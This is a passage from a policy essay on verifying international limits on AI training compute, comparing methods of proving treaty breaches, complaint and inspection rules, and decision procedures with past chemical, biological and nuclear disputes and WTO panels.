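Under the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will want, or whether anyone will accuse it. This is the biggest advantage AI has over chemistry in proving a breach, since nobody in Douma could have sealed an air sample before the attack. But the method covers only machines on the monitored network, and the paper leaves undeclared computers outside its scope.

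A simpler approach is to limit the network. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections only within small groups of chips, 128 for example, and slow ones between groups. In experiments with AI chips, MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that such limits separate training from ordinary use. MIRI, a research institute in California, has long campaigned for limits on AI. The approach may stop working, because developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

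Software can also try to recognise training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. If one cluster in 100 were breaking the rule, even a classifier with 95% accuracy would flag about five innocent clusters for each guilty one.

### Checking a declared training run

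A developer that declares a training run can prove a good deal about it by saving copies of the model along the way. Inspectors can't simply repeat the whole run and compare results because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two valid runs that begin from different random numbers produce different models. But if the developer has committed to a starting point and an order of training data, anyone can repeat a short stretch of the run and get almost exactly the same result.

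Inspectors choose some stretches at random and re-run them in a data centre that both sides trust. If 5% of the stretches are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Because of tiny rounding differences, the results never match perfectly, so inspectors also have to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Setting a stricter limit catches more false stretches but also rejects more honest ones.

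Tamper-evident logs make it harder to invent a record afterwards. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so anyone who altered one entry would have to alter all the later ones too. The checking procedure confirms that each step starts with the model the previous step ended with, and it ties the first entry to the declared starting model.

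Such a log can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was accurate when it was written, so the device that writes it has to be secure from the start. Even a perfect log of a declared run can't reveal a second run somewhere else, so inspectors still have to account for the chips.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can begin work without new technology if the accused state lets them in. They can count chips, compare them with the register, look for extra cables and interview staff. They can also confirm that a site is switched off, which is far easier than finding out what a running chip is computing.

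Whistleblowers can reveal what sensors miss, including a secret site or an order to cheat on a test. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Informants with a grudge can still be right. Wasil and colleagues note that an exile group opposed to Iran's government exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that international inspections then found Iran in violation of its obligations. The yellow rain investigators also had witnesses with a stake in the outcome, but they could not inspect the places those witnesses described.

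Intelligence agencies can search for evidence without the accused state's permission, by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. Third countries will find this evidence the hardest to judge because it is secret, which is also why intelligence did little to settle the yellow rain dispute.

### What is ready

| Method | Usable now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Yes, with access | A complete list of existing chips |
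| Remote location checks | Not yet at treaty standard | Keys that a government cannot extract |
| Security features on chips | Partly, for cooperative users | Protection against a state with physical control |
| Network monitoring | No | Tested devices and a secure place to check the data |
| Re-running samples | No, not between rivals | A data centre both sides trust; tests for faked code and data |
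| Tamper-evident logs | No, not for a treaty | Secure devices to write them |
| Inspections | Yes, with access | Permission, and protection for secrets |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Yes | Evidence that outsiders can check |

Scher and Thiergart thought that a chip register and physical counts would take less than a year to set up, and that remote location checks would take two to four years. They assumed strong political support and found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Baker and colleagues similarly found that informants and interviews could offer some assurance quickly, but that states could probably get around the technical systems until engineers had made substantial progress.

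Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on computation in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would be able to spread training over many small sites. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

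Newer work has added designs and prototypes, but no system that two rival governments could install now. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Chips that measure their own computing might take 18 months to four years to develop, and replacing enough of the old chips might take another four years. In a survey dated 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still considered the technical tools unready to deploy.

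David expects that a treaty to pause training today would therefore mean shutting data centres down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also requires owners to switch chips off as a fallback if inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. That would make breaches easier to prove, but it would also stop all the permitted work on those chips, so few governments are likely to accept it except in an emergency.

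### Weighing the two answers

The best argument that AI breaches are harder to prove is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. To keep dangerous models out of reach, a treaty would have to lower its cap on computing power over time, and each reduction would extend the treaty to smaller, less visible sites. A chemical weapons treaty doesn't need this kind of adjustment because the lethal dose of chlorine stays the same.

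Proving that a state has complied is also harder than proving that it has cheated. Evidence of one secret training run is enough to prove a breach, but inspectors must account for nearly every chip to rule one out. An honest government could open many buildings to inspectors and still face suspicion about another.

However, a treaty could require records before any dispute begins. At Douma, much of the physical evidence was gone before inspectors could examine it. A digital record does not deteriorate, and several laboratories can repeat the same check without using it up. Such records could also clear an accused state, which the BWC's meetings have never done. Advanced chips are also easier to trace than chlorine because few companies can make them.

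An undeclared data centre would be easier to prove than chemical weapons use if the site were large and not well hidden. An accuser could show a third country the building, and there would be little doubt about whose territory it was on. For sites below about 10 MW, or those a state has gone to great trouble to hide, a breach would probably be harder to prove than a chemical attack with victims and fresh samples.

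A breach of a compute cap would be harder to prove today than chemical weapons use, because the accused holds the decisive records and nobody independent checks them. A run several times over the cap might still be provable if its length and the number of chips were known. With reliable records from the first day and an agreed way of counting compute, a high cap could become easier to enforce than a ban on chemical weapons is now, at least in identifying who broke it. A cap near 10²⁴ FLOP would remain difficult to enforce, since a few hundred hidden chips could exceed it within months.

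A breach of a capability ban would be harder to prove than chemical weapons use, now and probably for a long time. Better hardware can confirm which model inspectors tested, but it can't settle how often a model must succeed, or with how much help, to count as having the banned capability. The ban would work best against models released to the public, because any government could run the same test and publish its method.

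## Rules for lodging and investigating a complaint

A compute cap would be easier to enforce if data centres kept reliable records from the first day. An accuser would still need someone neutral to check those records, and the accused would need protection from complaints made only to harass it or learn its secrets. We can roughly test any proposed rule against the weapons cases by asking whether it would have changed what happened and what drawbacks it would have had.

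### Starting an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection takes place only if enough Council members vote for it, as the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) shows.

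| | CWC challenge inspection | Test ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it |
| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of abstaining | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |
| Can the accuser or the accused vote? | No | No |
| Evidence the accuser may use | "All appropriate information" | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, or technical intelligence such as satellite images |
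| Inspections so far | None | None |

The treatment of abstainers would have mattered in 2022, when only three of the Security Council's 15 members, one of them an accused state, voted against Russia's proposed inquiry into Ukrainian laboratories. With the same votes, an investigation would have gone ahead under the CWC's rule but not under the test ban's. The charge against Syria would have passed under either rule. In 2021, 64% of the OPCW members that voted or abstained supported suspending Syria's rights, and the test ban's threshold is 59% of its Executive Council. The comparison is rough because different bodies were voting on different questions.

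The meeting in Geneva failed to clear Ukraine. An inspection might have done so, but Ukraine would have had to open its laboratories during an invasion, at the invader's request. This is a drawback of any rule that makes inspections easy to start.

The CWC's rule is generous, but no member had requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain, Germany, Iraq and Malaysia.

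Tucker gives several reasons for this. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and inspectors may find nothing, especially if the accuser doesn't know exactly where to send them. A request also looks hostile, and the Council may block it. The accused can retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's country. The United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting an inspection. After it bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, Paul Walker, an arms control specialist, asked why it had not sent inspectors if it knew so precisely where the sites were (*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020).

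Inspections under the test ban treaty have not begun, because the treaty has never entered into force. Several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its future inspectors have held exercises, but Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that the step before an inspection, in which states ask each other for clarification, has had far less attention. That seems a mistake, since a good clarification procedure would make many inspections unnecessary.

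An AI agreement could use both voting rules. A check of records that a neutral body already holds could go ahead unless a large majority objects, while entry to a military site could need a vote in favour. The test ban treaty already uses both. An inspection needs a vote in favour to begin, but it continues after the team's first progress report unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Tucker also suggests using challenge inspections first for minor ambiguities, such as whether a plant should have been listed. If states got used to inspections over small matters, asking for one would no longer look like an accusation of cheating.

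### A private commission

The United States and Russia handled complaints about long-range nuclear weapons in private. Under START I, a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. The commission's proceedings were confidential, and it decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the commission and ordinary diplomacy settled the disputes that arose. New START, which followed in 2011, set up a similar body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

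That commission stopped working when relations collapsed. Russia suspended inspections in August 2022. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing to resume them and that the commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check whether the other did.

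A private commission suits honest errors and unproven suspicions, because a government can withdraw a charge that the public never heard. It might have helped in 1997, if American officials had let Cuban experts privately examine the spray aircraft and its fuel records. It would not have helped with Russia's charge in 2022, because Russia wanted other states to hear it. Third countries also learn nothing from a private commission, and one side can stall indefinitely. If the United States and China set one up for AI, it should have a time limit, perhaps 30 days, after which either side could take the complaint to neutral investigators.

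### Ninety-nine compliance mechanisms

Researchers have also looked for patterns across treaties. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 people for two days to study its arms control data. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three groups: those the treaty's parties send to each other, those who work for a body the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

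In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous monitoring and use site visits as a backup.

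The finding about institutions is plausible, since a hundred states cannot easily inspect one another. But the percentages describe what negotiators chose, and a common design may still have worked badly. The study also reports that all ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance are in two-party treaties. This looks doubtful, because the test ban treaty, which is open to every state, contains such a clause in Article IV. Either the database missed that clause or it counts such clauses very narrowly. An AI treaty that protected satellite surveillance would therefore be less novel than the study suggests.

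One original proposal is to start some inspections automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no state has to make an accusation. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Director-General Arias told members that allegations of chemical weapons use were growing, but that under the treaty the Secretariat cannot start an investigation itself. Automatic inspections would address this weakness, but they would also produce false alarms. If monitors checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would raise 120 false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a question, and to a visit only if the answer is poor.

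### The complaint file and its screening

When a state does accuse another, the agreement could require a minimum file:

- the rule the other state has allegedly broken, with the place and dates
- the evidence, with its chain of custody
- the innocent explanations the accuser has considered
- the finding that would settle the matter in favour of the accused

Neutral staff would check the complaint before anyone else had to respond to it. The OPCW's Director-General already checks that a request for a challenge inspection contains the required information and can help the accuser complete it.

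Cuba's complaint would have passed easily. It named a flight, a date and a pest, and investigators would have known to examine the aircraft's tank. Staff would have returned Russia's complaint at once, asking for legible documents and for details of which work in which laboratory was illegal. Russia would also have had to say in advance what would satisfy it, making it harder to keep adding questions during the meeting. In the yellow rain case, staff would have asked for a second laboratory test. But Haig made his charge in a speech, and filing rules can't prevent a minister from doing that. At most, other governments could have asked why he had not filed a complaint.

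Screening by staff will wrongly reject some complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 complaints are sound, and that staff reject 80% of the baseless ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then 16 baseless and 18 sound complaints get through, which raises the sound share from 20% to 53% but loses two sound complaints. A rejected accuser should therefore be able to resubmit the complaint with better evidence or seek a vote for an inspection. Staff should also avoid judging whether a complaint is likely to be true, since they would then be deciding the case without an investigation.

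States also disagree about which evidence to admit. The test ban treaty accepts satellite and other technical intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* recounts that some negotiators opposed this because a few rich states have far more of this intelligence than others. The treaty partly compensates by giving every member equal access to the raw data from its monitoring stations. Its list of accepted evidence leaves out testimony from defectors and whistleblowers. That would be a serious omission in an AI agreement, because a secret training run may leave few other traces. The agreement's staff could interview these people confidentially and tell the accused party only what it needs to answer the charge.

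### Deadlines

The test ban treaty sets short deadlines. After a request, the accused has 72 hours to explain itself, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the Council receiving the request. Such deadlines would have helped most in the Cuban case, where inspectors could have examined the aircraft within weeks of Cuba's first question. Instead, the members did not meet until ten months after the flight. At Douma, a request on 8 April would have brought inspectors to the apartment block by 14 April, a week earlier than they came. That would have been useful, though Russian officers had already been there on 9 April.

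A short deadline does little good if inspectors can't get into the country. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named the border points where inspectors may enter, and 107 had not provided any information on radio frequencies for them to use. A short deadline can also be too short for an honest government, which may need more than three days to find out what one of its companies did and may get its first answer wrong. The rules should let it correct that answer without penalty, but the next step should begin when a deadline passes, whether or not the government has answered.

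### A duty to give access

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires an accused member to admit challenge inspectors but lets it protect secrets unrelated to the complaint. A similar requirement for Laos and Vietnam would probably have done more than any other rule to settle the yellow rain dispute, because neutral investigators could have searched the villages for munitions.

A treaty duty achieves little if a government ignores it, and inspectors in Syria learned most when the government wanted to cooperate. Assad's government declared only 26 sites, far fewer than the OPCW now suspects, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026, under the new government, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is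 National Security*. The new government has also handed over more than 100,000 documents.

A refusal therefore needs a consequence. Baker and colleagues mention two options. Other states could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. The presumption is risky because it can be wrong, as when Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had no banned weapons. Treating refusal as a separate breach is fairer, but a guilty state will readily admit to a minor breach to hide a major one, so the penalty for refusing access would have to be nearly as severe as the penalty for the suspected violation.

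Legislatures may weaken an inspection duty after diplomats have agreed to it. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis, and India adopted a similar restriction. Governments would probably restrict the transfer of AI records in the same way, so an agreement should let inspectors check those records inside the accused state, on computers that both sides have examined.

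### The price of an abusive complaint

Under the CWC, the Council can consider making an abusive accuser pay for the inspection. The test ban treaty's Council can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

Charging Russia for travel and laboratory work would have done little to deter its complaint in 2022. Losing the right to complain for two years might have deterred it, but only if some body could rule that the complaint was abusive. That penalty would hurt a small state more, and such a state might not complain even with good evidence.

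A complaint can fail without being abusive. In June 2023 OPCW investigators reported no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone had used toxic chemicals in two incidents at Kharbit Massasneh in Syria, according to the United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. Penalising every failed complaint would punish honest error. Cuba should not have been penalised, and neither should the United States for an honest mistake about yellow rain. A penalty should require proof that the accuser forged evidence, hid contrary evidence, or repeated a rejected charge without new evidence. Investigators can establish these things without having to judge a government's intent.

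### Choosing the investigators

Russia's 2022 draft would have let the accuser and one of the accused investigate the dispute between them. Members could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a list of experts from many countries. When a complaint arrived, each side could strike out some names, and the head of the inspectorate would pick the team from the remaining experts from third countries. A state that had struck out every expert it objected to would find it harder to call the rest biased. This might have weakened the later attacks on the Douma investigators, though Syria and Russia opposed naming a culprit at all and would have found other objections.

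An AI inspectorate would have trouble finding experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the best candidates also work for companies in the United States or China, the two countries most likely to be accuser and accused. The OPCW, which limits most staff to seven years, told its members in 2025 that the limit made it hard to keep the right mix of skills. It now has permission to rehire former inspectors. An AI inspectorate could borrow university researchers for a few weeks at a time, provided they declared their past employers and agreed not to join either side's companies for some years.

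### Routine inspections

If inspectors visit every large site on a schedule, a government can answer many of its questions without accusing anyone. Regular visits to the Ukrainian laboratories before 2022 would have produced an independent record of which microbes they held and what work they did. That would probably have helped Ukraine more than any rule about complaints, although Russia could still have said that the inspectors missed something. Routine visits would not have helped at Douma, where someone used an ordinary industrial chemical as a weapon.

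Inspections are expensive, and inspectors may spend their time in the wrong places. In 2005 the OPCW spent 15,519 inspector-days watching states destroy declared weapons and only 1,272 at chemical plants that made no listed chemicals but might have been able to make weapons. An inspectorate also depends on its members' dues. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget and planned to pause operations in December, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The United States, the largest payer, had paid only 20% of its share by October. An AI inspectorate that relied on the same country could run short of money just as it began to investigate an American company. A reserve worth two years of spending, collected when the agreement takes effect, would reduce that risk.

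### Evidence fixed before a dispute

The OPCW approves its laboratories before any dispute begins, and states could similarly settle four things before anyone lodges an AI complaint.

First, the treaty should set the formula for training compute. The same run can fall above or below a cap depending on the utilisation figure used, so the treaty should say how to measure utilisation and what figure to assume when records are missing. If the assumed figure is high, such as 50%, an operator has a good reason to keep its records. This is somewhat unfair to an operator that really achieved 30% but lost the proof.

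Operators could also deposit digital fingerprints (hashes) of their training records every day, to expose any later change. Hashes cannot restore deleted records, so a neutral party should also hold an encrypted copy of the basic logs of how many chips ran, for how long, and on which job. The copy should exclude the model's weights and training data. To stop the neutral party from reading the logs at will, the agreement could split the key among five holders and require any three of them to open a file. A spy might still steal enough pieces of the key, and the logs alone would reveal something about a company's plans.

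Finally, an agreement could require governments to report serious AI incidents within, say, 72 hours and to order the company involved to preserve its logs. Australia would then have heard sooner about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal. These reports would need some independent check, which the BWC's yearly declarations lack. The requirement might also discourage companies from looking for incidents, though milder penalties for those that report promptly would help.

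### A complaint about a compute cap

Suppose an agreement with these rules caps training at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. State B has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It says the chips trained a model for 90 days at 38% utilisation, using about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and then served customers for 60 days. State A suspects that the training continued for all 150 days. At 40% utilisation, that would use 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30% over the cap.

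| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A files heat images of the site, its calculation, and a statement that logs of genuine customer work would settle the matter |
| 1 | Staff find the file complete, ask A for the original images and order B to preserve its records |
| 4 | B replies that the last 60 days were customer work |
| 5 | A is not satisfied; no large majority votes to stop the inspection; both sides strike names from the list of experts |
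| 10 | Five investigators arrive, count the chips and open the duplicate logs |
| 11–35 | They compare B's records with the fingerprints and re-run samples of the training on a secure computer |
| 36–38 | B comments on the draft and marks any secrets unrelated to the complaint |
| 40 | All members receive the factual report |

The investigators find that the chips went on training the same model for 20 of the 60 "customer" days. For five other days, a recorder had failed and both copies of the log are missing. The remaining 35 days were customer work. The agreed formula gives:

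110 days at 38% + 5 days at the assumed 50% = 3.6 × 10²⁶ + 0.2 × 10²⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The factual report therefore puts the run about 4% below the cap, even on the least favourable assumption about the missing days, and finds that B's declaration was wrong about 20 days of training. A was right to suspect the declaration, although B had not exceeded the cap. Without the formula and the logs, A would have gone on claiming 5.2 and B 3.0, and third countries would have had little reason to prefer either figure.

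If B had refused access and withheld the key to its logs, the formula would have used 50% for all 150 days, giving 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This rule would give B a strong reason to open its records if it were innocent, and would prevent it from escaping with a minor charge of obstruction if it were guilty. The rule would be harsh on a government that had lost its logs through no fault of its own, so investigators should state whether each figure is based on the assumption or on measurement.

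The procedure depends on trusted recording devices that nobody can supply yet, and it could not show whether B had trained a second model elsewhere.

### Deterring true complaints and exposing secrets

Any rule that makes false complaints harder to file will also stop some true ones. Penalties and high standards of evidence are most likely to do this, because a state with a sound suspicion often has only part of the proof and may need an inspection to get the rest. Requiring a complaint to name a site, a date and the rule allegedly broken is less likely to, since investigators could do little without these details anyway.

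The CWC's record also suggests that political fears deter states from filing complaints more than the filing rules do. No member has requested a challenge inspection, even though it needs no majority to get one and the rules expose it to at most a bill. States fear a quarrel, retaliation and finding nothing. Making it easier to file would do little to reduce these fears. Routine visits and automatic triggers would do more, because no government has to make an accusation.

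The risk to secrets is harder to address. A state might file a plausible complaint just to get its experts near a rival's data centre. Under the CWC an accuser may send an observer only if the accused agrees, and an AI agreement could exclude the accuser's nationals altogether. Tucker wrote in the treaty's first decade that the OPCW had handled large amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. That record did not last, because an engineering assessment from Douma later leaked. Leaked model weights would do far more damage than a leaked report, so inspectors should never hold the weights. The secure computer could release only the totals that the formula needs, and the investigators could wipe it in front of both sides before leaving. Some governments will still think the risk too great, and they are unlikely to sign an agreement with strong inspections until engineers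 from rival states have tried and failed to compromise the equipment.

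## Rules for deciding and publishing the result

In the compute-cap example, investigators send a factual report to all members on day 40. The accused state can dismiss it as one team's opinion unless the agreement specifies who makes the official finding. Governments have used at least five rules for this.

### Five decision rules

| Rule | Who can block a finding | Who is most likely to leave | In a treaty between two states |
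|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member, including the accused | Hardly anyone | Either side can block |
| Consensus minus the parties | Any friend of the accuser or the accused | An accused state whose friends desert it | Nobody is left to decide |
| Qualified majority, such as two thirds | A large minority | States that lose vote after vote | Same as consensus |
| Panel report that stands unless members vote it down | No single state, once there is a panel | A powerful state that keeps losing | Works if the panellists come from other countries |
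| Court | A state that has not accepted the court's authority | A powerful state that loses | Works if both accept the court in advance |

Deciding by consensus keeps states in a treaty because it almost never produces a finding against any of them. Neither of the two BWC meetings, in 1997 and 2022, produced such a finding.

Under consensus minus the parties, a decision passes if no state other than the accuser and the accused objects. The organisation now called the OSCE, a security forum of European, Central Asian and North American states, adopted a version of this rule in January 1992 for clear and gross violations of its commitments. Members used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia, when no other member was willing to object. However, a single ally of the accused can block a decision under this rule. In 2022 seven states signed Russia's closing statement in Geneva, and any of them could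 have blocked a finding even if Russia, Ukraine and the United States had all been excluded from the decision.

The OPCW has shown that a qualified majority can act against a member, but some governments dislike how often it now votes. In November 2025 Wang Daxue, the head of China's delegation, complained that members were increasingly calling votes by default, according to China Daily (2025). Still, Syria stayed in the CWC after losing some of its rights in 2021, and Russia has stayed after losing four elections in a row. One reason may be that a country that leaves can no longer buy some of the chemicals the treaty controls from members. An AI agreement could discourage withdrawal in a similar way by restricting sales of advanced chips to non-members. It could also require 90 days' notice of withdrawal, as the CWC does, which would leave time to finish a 40-day investigation.

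An international court gives reasons for its decisions and does not depend on a vote of governments, but it needs the consent of the states it judges. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no authority over the case, and stopped taking part when it lost that argument. In October 1985 it announced that it would no longer accept the court's general jurisdiction. The court ruled against the United States in June 1986, and that October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for it to comply with the judgment. Nicaragua still got a public judgment with reasons, which no BWC complaint has produced.

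### WTO panels and the empty Appellate Body

Trade diplomats faced the same problem as the BWC for decades. Under the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, a ruling took effect only if no member objected, so the losing government could block it. *Arrested Norm Development* reports the European Economic Community's view that it was illogical for a government to be "judge and jury in its own case", but "equally illogical" to impose legal interpretations on a government that had never agreed to them.

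The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, reversed the rule. Independent panellists hear a complaint, and members adopt the panellists' report unless there is a consensus to reject it, which the winner can prevent by objecting. A government can delay the creation of a panel but cannot stop it alone. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused to accept a panel on its extra duties on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless all members present agree that it should not.

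The weak point was the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven jurists who heard appeals in teams of three. WTO members appoint the jurists by ordinary consensus, so one government could shut the body down by refusing every candidate. The United States did so, and since December 2019 the body has had too few jurists to hear an appeal. A losing government can now keep a panel's report from taking effect by appealing "into the void", because nobody can hear the appeal. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals and said there had been four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

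At the November meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. The Americans say the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and they list 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Their complaint resembles the European one under the GATT. Governments will accept losing a case more readily than they will accept a body that writes new rules for them.

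The trade system has kept working in part. By October 2026, members had brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing governments choose not to appeal, and a group including China, Brazil and the European Union has had its own appeal arrangement since 2020. But a procedure that depends on the loser's restraint would be least useful against a state that had deliberately broken an arms agreement.

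An AI agreement could avoid this deadlock with two default rules. If members can't agree on a new panellist, the head of the inspectorate should pick one at random from a list the members approved in advance. If nobody can hear an appeal within, say, 60 days, the panel's report should stand. WTO members are themselves discussing whether to make panel reports final.

With those defaults, a panel is the best of the five rules for an AI agreement, and one of only two that could work between the United States and China alone. The WTO's record is an imperfect guide, however, because most trade disputes concern published laws and tariffs, while an AI panel would have to establish facts that one side was hiding.

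### Findings and consequences

The panel should say what happened and leave the response to governments. If a finding automatically triggered sanctions, a government that relied on trade with the accused would have to dispute the finding to prevent sanctions. A separate vote on sanctions would let that government accept the finding and still oppose them.

The OPCW's experience only partly supports separating facts from consequences. The separation protects a finding from being blocked, but it doesn't make the accused accept it. Nobody voted on whether a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders at Douma, so no group of governments could vote the finding down. In 2021, 34 members abstained on suspending Syria's rights without having to deny what investigators had reported about earlier attacks. But Syria and Russia denounced the investigators, and 27 members had voted in November 2018 against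 the next year's budget, which included money for attribution.

Governments can also misplace the line between factual findings and political judgments. In Ukraine, the OPCW identifies the chemical but not who used it, treating blame as a political matter. Who dropped a grenade and who ran an AI training job are both questions of fact, and investigators should answer them when they have the evidence.

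Legal questions about what the rule means need to be handled separately from questions of fact, such as whether a run used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A panel may have to decide whether abandoned attempts count towards the cap to finish its case. Members could then decide by qualified majority whether that interpretation applies to later cases, which would address much of the American objection to the Appellate Body.

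### Five grades of finding

A panel that can only say "breach" or "no breach" will often have to overstate its evidence or say nothing. Five grades would let it be more exact. The examples are claims from earlier disputes that would probably have received each grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The evidence leaves no reasonable alternative | Chlorine gas was present in the Douma apartment block |
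| Probable | More likely than not, but a reasonable alternative remains | A Syrian crew flew the helicopter |
| Undetermined | The evidence points both ways, or investigators could not reach it | An American aircraft dropped insects on Cuba |
| Unsupported | The accuser had a fair chance to present evidence, and none of it makes the charge more likely | Ukrainian laboratories did weapons work for the United States |
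| Contradicted by the evidence | The evidence shows that the claim is false | The yellow spots from Laos were a factory-made powder |

Each claim needs its own grade. In the yellow rain case, a panel could have found that bees made the spots and left undetermined whether someone had used another chemical in Laos. Separate grades would also address a complaint by Azar Dzhioev, Russia's deputy envoy to the OPCW. According to Balakirev, Dzhioev said in November 2026 that accusers word their charges as if everything had already been confirmed.

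Unlike "probable", which describes how likely an event is, "unsupported" describes how little the accuser has shown. In O'Neill's terms, the evidence for an unsupported charge has a likelihood ratio of about one, so the grade does not declare the accused innocent.

Grading a charge "unsupported" takes away a useful argument from the accuser. After the 2022 meeting ended without consensus, Russia could say that its questions were still pending, and the meeting's report did not contradict it. Had a panel graded the charge unsupported, Russia could have disagreed, but it could no longer have cited the official result as proof that the matter was open, and it would have needed new evidence to reopen the case.

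When there is no official finding, governments issue their own conclusions. In late 2022, 54 CWC members declared that there was "no substance" behind Russia's claims that Ukraine planned to use chemical weapons, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022). They may well have been right, but the United States was among them, so anyone who distrusted it could ignore the statement.

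In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gave a clear negative finding on documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, VOA reported. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded", as quoted in The Independent. Four days later an internal CIA report, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), said the CIA did not dispute his conclusion about the documents.

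Under the five grades, the claim that the papers were genuine would be contradicted by the evidence. The wider claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa would be unsupported, since a forged letter does not prove that no real deal existed. ElBaradei allowed for this by offering to examine new evidence. He also rejected the claim that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated it later in the same session, according to Democracy Now!'s *US UK relied on forged document* (2003). The invasion began less than two weeks later.

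### When "unsupported" is the wrong answer

A panel that too readily rules accusations "unsupported" will protect guilty states. In 1980 the United States questioned the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed infected meat and kept foreign investigators away. A hasty panel might have closed the case, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet military had caused the outbreak.

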